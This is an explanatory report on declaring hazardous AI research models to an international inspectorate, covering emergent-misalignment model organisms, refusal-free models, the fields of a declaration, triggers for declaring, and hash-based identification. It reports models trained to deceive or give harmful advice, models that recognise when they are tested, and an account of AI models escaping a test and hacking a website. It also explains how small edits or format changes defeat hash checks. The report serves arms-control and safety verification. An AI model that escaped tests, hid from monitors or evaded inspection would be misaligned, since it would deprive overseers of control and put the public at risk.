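# Declaring hazardous AI research models to an international inspectorate: hashes, lineage, training data, purpose, holders and retention dates

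## Hazardous research models and what a treaty declaration does

A hazardous research model is an AI model that researchers have made or altered for study and that would be dangerous or prohibited outside that study. Researchers have trained some of these models to deceive their users or give harmful advice. Others answer requests that a commercial model would refuse. Safety researchers need such models, much as virologists need live virus, because they can't find out whether a test detects a fault, or whether a treatment removes it, without a model that has the fault.

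An international agreement to limit dangerous AI would have to settle how to treat hazardous research models. It could set up a register, under which states or laboratories may keep such a model but must declare it to an international inspectorate, giving among other things a hash of its files, its purpose and the date by which they will delete it. Banning these models outright would stop a good deal of safety research, and exempting them outright would probably be worse, since anyone with a forbidden model could call it research. No agreement in force requires such declarations, but treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear material have required declarations for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

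### Weights, adapters, checkpoints and hashes

A trained language model is stored as a set of files containing numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model behaves. A model with 14 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 28 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Anyone with the files and a suitable computer can run the model. The files can be copied in minutes while the originals stay in place, which makes a model unlike almost everything arms inspectors have had to count so far.

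Training sets a model's weights through a great many small adjustments that bring its output closer to what its developers want. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, called the base model, to change some part of its behaviour, usually with far fewer examples. It typically costs a small fraction of what the original training cost, so researchers who want a hazardous model usually alter an existing one rather than build one from nothing.

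The alteration can change every weight, or developers can leave the base model alone and store the change in an adapter, a small file of additional weights that software combines with the base model to alter its behaviour. A common design, low-rank adaptation, works on the matrices (large tables of numbers) inside the model. If a matrix W has d rows and k columns, storing a new version of it takes d × k numbers. The adapter instead stores two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, which together take only r(d + k) numbers. The software then runs the model with W + BA in place of W. The number r is the adapter's rank. One widely used 14-billion-weight model contains matrices of 5,120 by 13,824. Each has about 71 million entries, while a rank-1 adapter for it has 18,944 and fits in a file of about 38 kilobytes, small enough to e-mail.

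Developers also save the model's weights at intervals during training, in case a run crashes or a later stage makes the model worse. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, is a complete working model, so a project meant to make one hazardous model can easily end with dozens of slightly different ones on disk.

Tracking so many near-identical files requires names that do not depend on honest labelling. A hash can serve as such a name. It is a short string that a standard program computes from a file, and in practice no two different files share the same one. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different string.

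### Three kinds of hazardous research model

AI researchers borrowed the term "model organism" from biology, where it refers to species such as fruit flies and mice that are studied as stand-ins for harder subjects. In AI, it means a model deliberately trained to show a specific fault, such as deception, so that researchers can study that fault. One well-documented family of these models shows emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow sort of bad example, originally insecure computer code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. One such model stated that AI should enslave humans. Experts surveyed before publication had not expected the finding. The best of the original open models was a poor model organism, however, because it gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent ones about a third of the time.

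*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) describes improved research models that, at their peak, gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time and stayed coherent in 99% of answers. The effect appeared in all nine base models the team tried, which came from three model families and were as small as 0.5 billion weights. A single rank-1 adapter on a 14-billion-weight model was enough to produce the effect without a full fine-tune, with misalignment rates between 9.5% and 21.5% depending on the subject of the training examples. The team published all of this work, including the fine-tuned models.

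A half-billion-weight model that recommends pyramid schemes threatens few people, but the same fault would be more dangerous in a model able to run a cyberattack. The hazard depends on the base model's abilities as much as on the fault. The assessment also depends on who is measuring. The 40% figure comes from eight open-ended questions, with the answers scored by a second AI model. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A reader of the team's post objected that bad medical advice and bad relationship advice are both just bad advice, so the misalignment was less broad than claimed. The team replied that advice to murder one's husband is far removed from advice to take the wrong vitamin. Both arguments have some merit, and the parties to a treaty that made "misaligned" models declarable would face the same disagreement.

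Such models can stay useful for a long time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026) still uses medical, finance and sports model organisms, and reports misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% on 168 questions, each answered eight times.

Models with their refusals removed are a simpler case. Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, but those refusals make it harder to measure what a model can do. OpenAI had this problem with gpt-oss, whose weights it published in August 2025. The released version scored zero on one biology test because it declined to answer. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore also tested a version that almost never refused and had kept its general abilities. They note that "uncensored" versions of many open models already circulate in public.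 This complicates a register, because a laboratory's research copy may differ from a model on a public website only in who made it and why.

The same OpenAI team later made a third kind of model, trained towards dangerous abilities to estimate the worst case. A company cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them, so the safety of the released version is little assurance against what others might train it to do. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know what a skilled adversary could turn gpt-oss into with a computing budget in the millions of dollars but no means of building such a model from scratch. They therefore trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

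The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI altered for biology scored slightly higher than o3, an OpenAI model whose weights were never public, on one of the company's four tests and lower on the other three. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two scored about the same. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered models did not reach "High" in either field. That finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, but the company kept the altered versions to itself.

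The result holds for one model in August 2025 and is little evidence about the stronger open models released since. Had the answer been yes, which is the awkward case for a register, OpenAI would have held a working model of the kind the study was meant to warn about, probably along with a series of checkpoints. A smaller complication is that the team started from a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss, not the published version, so an inspector who knew only the published model's hash would not recognise the base model.

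### What a declaration does in arms control

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to declare its chemical weapons within thirty days of the treaty's taking effect for it. Most states without nuclear weapons give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an initial report on their nuclear material and keep it up to date. These documents are largely tables. A state intent on cheating can lie in them, so it is fair to ask what they achieve.

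Even a false declaration is useful, because it fixes a state's account on a date, over an official's signature, and the state cannot later change that account to fit what inspectors find. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA's laboratory analyses pointed to several operations over several years. The declaration made those results a contradiction that North Korea had to explain, and when it refused the agency access to two sites that might have settled the matter, the agency's board found it in non-compliance.

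A declaration also gives inspectors something to test. They can visit a laboratory and check whether a file with a particular hash is on a particular machine, as the laboratory reported in March, but they can't determine whether a country has dangerous AI models by visiting a building.

Once a treaty obliges states to declare a class of items, possessing an undeclared one is itself a breach, and inspectors need not prove what the holder meant to do with it. This matters more for research models than for most weapons, because a safety laboratory's refusal-free model may differ from a criminal's only in its purpose. The holder of such a model could always tell an inspector that it was for safety research, and that might be true. A register lets the inspector check instead whether the model was declared before the visit.

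Chemical weapons law already handles dangerous research materials in this way. A state may keep up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, including nerve agents, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, subject to declaration and inspection. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals need not declare, which spares many small laboratories paperwork. A similar exemption based on size would not work for AI models, because a 38-kilobyte adapter is as much of a problem as a 28-gigabyte hazardous model if it can turn an ordinary copy of that model into the hazardous one. A threshold for models would have to depend on what the model can do, which requires testing, or on how its makers altered it, which requires relying on their word or their training records.

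Anyone can download the published emergent-misalignment model organisms, so no government could list every copy on its territory. A duty to do so would put every state in breach from the first day. An agreement would therefore have to exempt published models or limit the duty to particular institutions.

Nuclear inspectors check a state's declaration for correctness, meaning that what it declared is true, and for completeness, meaning that it declared everything it had to. Until 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it where it was supposed to be, while Iraq pursued a large secret enrichment programme elsewhere. Iraq's declaration was mostly accurate, but it omitted a weapons programme. The agency has since treated completeness as part of its job. Completeness is much harder to check than correctness, because inspectors can finish checking a list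 of declared items, but a search for undeclared ones has no definite end.

Verifying declared items is easier than finding undeclared ones, and the difference is likely to be greater for AI models than for nuclear material. Comparing a file with its declared hash takes a few minutes of computing and none of the chemical analysis used on nuclear samples. An undeclared copy of a model is likely to be harder to find than an undeclared enrichment plant, because the plant needs large halls and a great deal of equipment, while the copy needs only a disk.

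### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are a long way from declaring hazardous research models to an international inspectorate. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large-scale AI training and dangerous AI research, with verification because the parties do not trust one another. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, the two governments agreed to talk about AI safety, which the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* ranks among the summit's most important outcomes. By November they had a modest agenda of exchanging methods for testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed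 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 other countries, with the European Commission, had asked for more, including mandatory testing before release and perhaps a new international body to verify compliance. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Britain, France and Japan did join six other governments and nine companies in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) of 9 November, which names verification as urgent and acknowledges the risk from removing models' safeguards, but does not require anyone to declare a model. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by American, Chinese and other authors, sets out ways to check AI commitments through oversight,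 technical proofs and computing infrastructure, and acknowledges that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Presidents Trump and Xi had met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, though *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how that will work. They expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December. An inspectorate would be a new AI oversight body, and Washington plans to press the G20 members there not to create any, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026).

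## The contents of a declaration

A declaration of a hazardous research model needs at least six fields: an identifier with a hash, the base model, the training data, the purpose, who holds the model and where, and a retention date. This list is based on what an inspector would have to find out. No treaty or law prescribes it, although regulators already collect several of the items for other reasons.

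An invented laboratory serves as an example for this list. It has one base model of 70 billion weights, which takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. Its researchers have run 40 experiments on that model, each adding a fault or removing a safeguard, and have saved ten checkpoints per experiment. They keep every checkpoint as full weights instead of adapters, so the laboratory holds 400 hazardous models made from the same base, or 56 terabytes of files. The base model is ordinary, so it has no entry of its own in the declaration.

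### The six fields

The identifier and hash let an inspector check whether the files on a disk have been declared. The identifier is a serial number that the national authority issues so that people can refer to the entry in letters. The hash links that number to one exact set of files. The laboratory must compute the hash because only it has the files, and this takes a few minutes for a model of this size.

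The base-model field records the model the researchers started from, again with a hash. It is the quickest guide to how dangerous the resulting model could be. The engineer who launched the training run can copy this information from the run's settings. A laboratory that downloaded its base model often can't trace the lineage further back, because it doesn't know what the model's makers built it from.

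Training data shows how the researchers changed the model, which is a risk because it also shows how someone else could repeat the change. Researchers know the few thousand examples they used for fine-tuning but seldom know what went into another company's base model, so the training data field can reasonably cover only the laboratory's own training steps. Researchers who remove refusals by editing the weights directly, without training, would have to describe the edit instead.

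The purpose field gives the reason the laboratory may hold the model. The head of the project has to write it, and someone senior at the institution should sign it, since the research exemption depends on it. The laboratory's computing staff are the people to ask about who has copies, where they are and who can open them, because a researcher may not know that a backup system copied the files overnight.

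The retention date is the day by which the holders will have deleted every copy. The researcher proposes it, but the national authority should be able to bring it forward, because researchers tend to think they might need a model again.

Here is one of the 400 entries in full, with invented hashes. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | HRM-0164 (experiment 17, checkpoint 4 of 10) |
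| Hash of the weights | 9f2c41d07be8563ac1e5a8047d39b62f50ab93ee1748dc6be27f06195a4bc8d3 |
| Base model | The laboratory's general model, 70 billion weights, hash 3b70e6f12a9d8c4507d4be918f63a2c0e85913bc4df7602a916ec0357ad8f24b; one fine-tuning run that changed all weights |
| Training data | 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers, written by another AI model; about 3 million tokens; dataset hash c4186fa2d90b57e372ed3a5fb8c609141fa7509c6e2bd843ab35f7e0841dc296; checkpoint saved 40% of the way through |
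| Purpose | To test whether two auditing methods detect harmful medical advice, and how early in training they do so |
| Holders and places | The laboratory only; one copy, on storage cluster B at the main site; eight named researchers have access |
| Retention date | 30 September 2027 |
| Signed | Head of research security, 14 March 2027 |

An inspector at storage cluster B could confirm the model's hash, location and size in an afternoon. The purpose is harder to confirm, because someone who wanted to hurt patients could use the same file.

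The entry does not include a measure of how dangerous the model is. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed national registers of commercial frontier models that would include test results, training compute, architecture, hardware and security standards. Their proposal has no field for a deletion date, presumably because companies don't plan to delete the models they sell. Test results would help an inspectorate decide which laboratories to visit first, but they go out of date as tests improve, and a register sorted by danger would show a thief which models to steal. It is probably better for the laboratory to keep the results and show them when asked. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists keeping records and disclosing them on request among 28 ways to check restrictions on AI research. He rates it as easier and more acceptable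 than stationing auditors in a laboratory, but weaker as evidence.

### From the laboratory to the inspectorate

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies and laboratories report to their own government, whose national authority deals with the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague. Model declarations would probably also go through national governments, because a treaty binds states, and a state is responsible for what its laboratories leave out.

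The laboratory would compile the entry using information from its researchers and computing staff. The national authority would check that the entry is complete, issue the identifier and look for inconsistencies, such as two laboratories declaring the same hash when only one lists the other as a holder. It would then sign the entry and send it to the inspectorate, which would record the time of receipt and add the entry to the register.

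The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes most of these mechanisms, though for other purposes. Each party would create or empower a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers working near forbidden topics and to penalise violations. A central Coalition Technical Body would receive declarations. It would pass everything it received to the United States and China and could not "filter or withhold" any of it, so both governments would see an entry from a laboratory in Toronto.

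Each step takes time, so the register will always lag behind what is on the laboratories' disks. If a national authority forwarded entries only once a quarter, an inspector could find a properly declared model that was missing from the register through no fault of the laboratory. Dated receipts would deal with this by showing when the laboratory filed with its government. The laboratory would be in compliance from that day, and the government would have its own deadline for forwarding the entry. A receipt is weaker evidence when the government owns the laboratory, as it does a military one, because the same state issues the receipt and benefits from it.

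### What should trigger a declaration

Someone at the laboratory has to decide whether a model needs an entry. Drafters could base the duty to declare on the researchers' intent, the model's behavior, its capabilities, or the amount of computing used to make it.

Compute is the easiest of these to measure, and Scher and colleagues base their training limits on it. Under their draft, a party must report any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations before it starts, and inspectors must approve it. The draft forbids training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or above 10<sup>23</sup> for further training of an existing model. They would have preferred limits based on what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. The draft counts fine-tuning as training, so the invented laboratory's experiments fall under these rules in principle.

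In practice, the experiments fall far below the thresholds. A standard estimate of the operations in a training run is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For experiment 17, that is 6 × 70 billion × 3 million, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>, roughly one eight-thousandth of the reporting threshold. If the other experiments are of similar size, all 40 together use about 0.5% of the threshold. The draft leaves runs below the threshold free of oversight.

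Lowering the threshold would not help much. Scher (2026) cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Fine-tuning a hazardous model can take even less, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also catch much harmless work by students and small companies. A compute trigger is better suited to a project like OpenAI's worst-case study, which assumed an adversary with millions of dollars to spend. Under the draft's assumptions, 10<sup>22</sup> operations take about a week on 16 H100s, which cost thousands of dollars to rent for that time.

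A declaration requirement triggered by dangerous ability would cover the models that matter most and exempt the weakest. But it requires a test, and a model may score well on a safety test only because the tester did not try hard enough or because the model, like gpt-oss, declined to answer. Scher (2026) notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

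Using measured behaviour as the trigger for declaration has the same problem, and the threshold would also be disputed. A threshold of 20% misaligned answers would make only some of the published emergent-misalignment models declarable, and a laboratory could change which side of it a model falls on by choosing different questions. A trigger based only on behaviour also rewards laboratories for not testing their models, since an untested model has no score.

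Declaring intent requires no test, because researchers who set out to make a model deceptive or remove its refusals know this before they start, whatever the size of the run. They can therefore file beforehand, which fits the proposal in Scher (2026) that high-risk laboratories register their research plans in advance. Scher notes that registration mostly prevents accidental violations, but it also leaves a cheat with fewer excuses. If forbidden work turns up in a laboratory that had to register, either the authority misjudged the plan or the laboratory evaded the process.

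A rule based on intent does not cover models made hazardous by accident, such as the first emergently misaligned models. A developer can also lie about a project's purpose, though inspectors may be able to detect the lie from the training data.

The most workable rule would probably require declarations at two points. A laboratory would declare before training whenever it intends to add a dangerous fault or remove a safeguard, unless the base model is too weak to matter. It would also declare within a few days of finding that any other model has such a fault or a dangerous ability. The second duty needs a minimum standard of testing, because otherwise the easiest way to comply would be not to test.

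### Files, runs and projects

The invented laboratory has 400 sets of weights from 40 training runs, and those runs might belong to five research projects. A register could therefore hold 400, 40 or five entries for it.

A declaration with five broad entries would suit the laboratory best but would be the least useful to inspectors. An entry such as "research on deceptive models, 2027" would cover almost any file an inspector found, including one made last week for a customer, so hardly anything on the laboratory's disks would count as undeclared.

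Separate entries for each file give inspectors something exact to compare, but they repeat a lot of information. The ten checkpoints from experiment 17 have the same base model, training data and purpose, and usually the same holders and retention date. At six fields per model, the laboratory would fill in 2,400 fields for its 400 models. One form per experiment, with the five shared fields and a list of ten hashes, would reduce the total to 600 without losing information. McKernon and colleagues suggest something similar for commercial models, which developers could group into families. They would also let developers update information only for the most capable models in a family. That shortcut is unsafe for research models, because the most dangerous checkpoint isn't necessarily the most capable one.

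The shared form needs to let a single checkpoint have its own holders and retention date, because researchers often keep only the best checkpoint and delete the rest, or send one to a partner. Software can do most of the record-keeping, since a program that saves a checkpoint can also compute its hash and add it to the list.

Short-lived checkpoints are harder to declare. A long training run may save a checkpoint every hour and overwrite it the next, so declaring each one would leave the inspectorate with a huge number of records of files that no longer exist. Exempting checkpoints deleted within, say, a week would remove most of these records, but it would also let a dishonest laboratory copy a checkpoint on the sixth day and report the file as deleted. The training run itself should therefore have an entry, even if no checkpoint is kept beyond the exemption period.

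In the rest of the example, each checkpoint counts as one entry, so the register holds 400, in 40 groups of ten.

### The chip register as a pattern

The closest template for such a register covers hardware. Article V of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues applies to any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party must gather these clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, connections and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days.

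A party must also give 14 days' notice before moving chips, at home or abroad, and the Coalition Technical Body must approve the move, which inspectors may watch. Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until their owner destroys them under supervision, by an approved method, and submits a destruction certificate.

The 120-day deadline would work for models. At one gigabyte a second, the hypothetical laboratory could hash all 56 terabytes in about 16 hours. It would spend most of the 120 days finding forgotten checkpoints and working out why they were made.

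Updates every ninety days are too infrequent if they are the only filings. A chip stays in service for years, but researchers can make, use and delete a model within two weeks, so it might never appear in a quarterly register. Laboratories would therefore have to file when they start a run or send a copy elsewhere. The quarterly update would then serve as a check that the register still matches the models on their disks.

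The rules on identity and quantity fail more seriously. A serial number identifies one chip, but every copy of a file has the same hash. An inspector who finds a file with a declared hash on an undeclared disk therefore learns only that somebody has an extra copy of a registered model. The number of copies may also change overnight, unlike the number of chips in a hall.

A 14-day notice period makes little sense for files. An ordinary data-centre connection of ten gigabits a second can copy a 140-gigabyte model in under two minutes, and the original stays where it was. Running a model involves copying it from storage to the machine that will run it, so a literal version of the rule would require two weeks' notice and international approval before each experiment. The notice could sensibly apply only when a copy goes to a new holder or leaves the declared site. Even then, the rule would rely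 on holders' honesty, because inspectors would have trouble picking out one file in a data centre's traffic.

Destruction certificates also lose most of their value when applied to models instead of chips, because a certificate for a deleted file shows at best that one copy is gone. The rule that a chip counts as working until its owner proves otherwise would still suit models well. An entry would stay open, and the laboratory would stay answerable for the model, until the inspectorate accepted the evidence of deletion.

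### What present rules collect

The most detailed form now in use is the European Union's *Model Documentation Form*. It is part of the *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI models, which companies may sign as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Four of the six fields have a counterpart in the form.

| Field | Nearest item in the EU form | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
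| Identifier and hash | Model name; evidence of authenticity, such as a hash, where available | Regulators; companies building on the model see only the name |
| Base model | Names of any marketed models from which the provider made this one | Regulators and companies building on the model |
| Training data | Types of source, methods of selection, amount | Regulators; companies building on the model see the types of source |
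| Purpose | Intended or prohibited uses | Regulators and companies building on the model |
| Holders and places | None | |
| Retention date | None | |

A company completes the form when it puts a model on the market, and keeps old versions for ten years afterwards. It gives regulators the items meant for them only when the EU's AI Office requests them and states a legal basis and purpose. The European Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

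A European laboratory could hold all 400 models in the invented example without documenting any of them under the AI Act. The Act exempts models that developers make and use solely for scientific research, and it doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market.

The code comes closer to covering holders, the missing field, in its security rules for the most capable models. ASIS, an association of security professionals, lists among these rules a secure internal registry of the devices and locations that hold the weights of unreleased models. The registry stays inside the company, but a firm that already keeps one could fill in the holders field with little extra work. Companies must protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them. The code waives these protections for any model less capable than one already available for download. This is sensible for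 commercial secrets but unhelpful for research models, because the models are compared only on capability, without considering any fault that researchers have added.

California's SB 53 covers models that a company has not released. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains. The office receives the summaries through a confidential portal. Reports of serious incidents must also state whether the incident involved internal use, according to the statute's text at Counsel Stack. A hazardous research model might well appear in one of these summaries, but the law doesn't require a list of models or any of the six fields. It normally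 wouldn't cover a university laboratory.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces as it puts SB 53 into practice. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state in August to strengthen it, after OpenAI's own models escaped a test and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. New York and Illinois have also enacted similar laws, which *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

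Neither the EU form nor SB 53 covers who holds a model's weights, but the federal government once collected this information. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies developing the largest models, generally those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, to report who owned and possessed the weights and how they protected them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

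The Trump administration's arrangement, created by an order of June 2026, is voluntary. Companies may give the government access to powerful new models up to 30 days before release, but the government has no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that officials completed the framework in August, but they did not publish it. A review before release would also miss models that their makers never intend to release. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. A ban on sharing might not affect a register of hashes and dates, but it could stop foreign inspectors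 from opening the model files to check the entries.

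## Identifying a model by the hash of its weights

The 64-character hash in entry HRM-0164 has the form of a SHA-256 output. SHA-256, one of the most widely used hash functions, processes a file in 64-byte blocks. The invented laboratory's 140-gigabyte model has about 2.2 billion of them. The function mixes each block into a running 256-bit value, and the value after the last block is the hash. The calculation uses no secret or random input, so an inspector who runs it on the same file gets the same hash.

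Similar files do not have similar hashes. The stored forms of "hello" and "Hello" differ by one bit, but their SHA-256 hashes begin with 2cf24dba and 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a model's weights from their hash, so a laboratory can hand over the hash without revealing the weights.

### From files to a signed manifest

A model usually consists of several files. Besides the weights, it has a configuration file, which gives the shape of the network, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Developers also split the weights into chunks. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) notes that Hugging Face recommends about 20 gigabytes per chunk, so the invented laboratory's model would probably fill seven files.

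A manifest groups these files by listing each one with its hash. The closest thing to a standard manifest for AI is the OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation released in June 2025. One OMS manifest can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets, and a digital signature covers the whole manifest (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

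The signing program first hashes every file. For very large models, it can hash portions of a file separately so that many processors share the work. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest with a fixed order and layout, so that the same list always produces the same bytes. An industry group's paper, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), suggests also computing a root hash at this point, a single string that stands for the entire model. The program then signs the manifest with a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can first check the signature and then recompute the hashes, as Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) does. NVIDIA has signed every model in its public NGC catalogue since March 2025, which shows that the procedure already works at scale.

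In Red Hat's demonstration, an engineer signed a small IBM model, deleted its configuration file and ran the check again. The check failed, although the weights had not changed. A customer would want that result, but a missing configuration file should not hide a hazardous model from an inspector. A register should therefore record one hash for the weights alone and another for the whole manifest. The second hash is useful because a different tokenizer or configuration can change how a model behaves while its weights stay the same. The treaty would also have to specify which files to include, because the signing software lets the signer leave some out.

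A valid signature shows that somebody with a particular key signed these files and that nobody has altered them since. It is not evidence that the model is safe or that its description is true. A laboratory could label a deceptive model as a translation tool, sign it, and the signature would pass every check. Google, which helped develop the software, points out that the guarantee also assumes nobody had compromised the computers used to train the model. A thief with the signing key could sign anything. Sigstore's default method reduces that risk by issuing certificates that expire soon after use and by recording each signing in a public log. A public log would be unsuitable for hazardous models because rivals could watch a laboratory's output, but the software also works with a private log, which an inspectorate could run.

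Signatures can also link a state's successive declarations. Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), suggest that each periodic declaration include a hash of the previous signed one. Rewriting an old entry would then break the link to every later declaration.

### Checking one piece with a Merkle tree

With an ordinary file hash, an inspector has to read the whole file to check any part of it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The laboratory cuts its 140 gigabytes of weights into pieces of 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes), which gives about 133,500 pieces, and hashes each one. These hashes are the leaves of the tree. The laboratory then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves half as many, and repeats this until a single hash remains, the root. Seventeen rounds can handle at most 131,072 leaves, so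 this tree has a depth of 18. The declaration needs only the root, which is 32 bytes long.

Suppose the inspector asks for piece 90,000. The laboratory supplies the piece and 18 hashes, one from each level of the tree, totaling 576 bytes. The inspector hashes the piece, joins the result to the first supplied hash and hashes the pair, then does the same with the second, and so on. After 18 rounds the result should equal the declared root. A match proves that the piece belongs to the declared file at that position.

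Philippe and colleagues designed their hash tree for North Korea's nuclear sites. They laid a grid of 151,200 points over the country and gave each point a leaf, which makes the tree 18 levels deep. North Korea could hand over the root at the start of negotiations and reveal the sites one at a time, but it couldn't change the list in between. A state could declare its models in the same way, though it would need extra protection for entries that a rival might guess.

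One matching piece is no evidence about the other roughly 133,500. If 1% of the pieces differed from the declared file, an inspector would need to check about 300 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one that differed. This would require reading about 0.3 gigabytes instead of 140, but it would probably miss an edit confined to a few pieces, so an inspector who has the whole file might as well hash all of it.

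### How a declared model loses its hash

Because a hash is sensitive to any change in the file, it is hard to forge but easy to evade. The laboratory's model contains 1.12 trillion bits. Flipping the least significant bit of one weight would not noticeably affect the model's answers, but the new file's hash would be unrelated to the declared one. Anyone with a little programming experience could do this in a minute.

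Engineers also routinely change hashes without meaning to hide anything. They may convert a model to another file format because their software requires it, or split the same weights into more files. Model-sharing sites often offer a single model in several formats. Engineers also often store each weight in eight bits instead of 16, which is called quantization, so that the model can run on fewer chips. This cuts the laboratory's file to about 70 gigabytes and rounds nearly every number in it, usually with little effect on the model's behaviour.

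Merging an adapter into its base model also changes the hash without changing how the adapted model behaves. If a laboratory has declared a base model and a 38-kilobyte adapter as two files, and an engineer then saves the combined weights, W + BA, the new 28-gigabyte file will match neither declared hash.

The Coalition for Secure AI wants producers to sign every fine-tuned, distilled or quantized version separately. That is reasonable for companies that publish a few versions of a product, but a research laboratory with 400 hazardous models would soon have thousands of entries, many for files that existed for only a few hours.

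A match is therefore much stronger evidence than a mismatch. If the hash of a file on a disk equals one in the register, the file is identical to the one the laboratory declared. If no entry matches, the file may be a new model or a converted copy of a declared one. Inspectors who treated every mismatch as a violation would constantly accuse honest laboratories, but they would let almost any model through if they took a laboratory's word that it had only converted a declared one.

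The fairest rule would probably be to have the laboratory repeat the conversion in front of the inspector, running the same program with the same settings on the declared file, and then hash the result. If the hash matches that of the unexplained file, the file is accounted for. This works for conversions that produce identical bytes every time, provided the laboratory recorded the program's version and settings. In other cases, inspectors would need tests that can identify an altered model from its weights or behaviour.

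### Canonical formats, tensor hashes and separate adapters

Drafters could prevent many innocent mismatches by agreeing on a canonical format, a single way to write out a model before hashing it. The format would fix the order and names of the tensors (the tables of numbers that make up the weights), the way each number is stored, and the treatment of comments and other extras. This is difficult because programs use different names for the same tensor, and some store two or three matrices as one. CNCF (2025), a foundation for cloud-computing software, has a project for a common way to package and distribute models. That would be a useful start, but two laboratories could still package the same model as different bytes.

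Another remedy is to hash every tensor separately, which would give inspectors partial matches. Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation mentions tensors as a possible unit, but the software so far supports only files and parts of files. In the 14-billion-weight model organism with a single rank-1 adapter, merging the adapter changes one matrix and leaves several hundred other tensors unchanged. The merged file's hash would match no known model, but inspectors could use the tensor hashes to recognize the original model and identify the altered matrix. A full fine-tune usually changes every tensor, so this method would find no matches.

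The third option is to declare the base and the adapter separately and let inspectors combine them when necessary. This suits laboratories that work with adapters. It also lets an inspector who finds a merged file repeat the merge and compare hashes. The declaration has to state how the software rounds the sums, because a merge at higher precision can produce slightly different weights.

| Change to the declared model | Hash of each file | Canonical format | Hash of each tensor | Separate base and adapter |
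|---|---|---|---|---|
| New file format or different split | No match | Match | Match | No match |
| Adapter merged into one matrix | No match | No match | All but one tensor match | Match after repeating the merge |
| Lower precision | No match | No match | No match | No match |
| One bit changed in every tensor | No match | No match | No match | No match |

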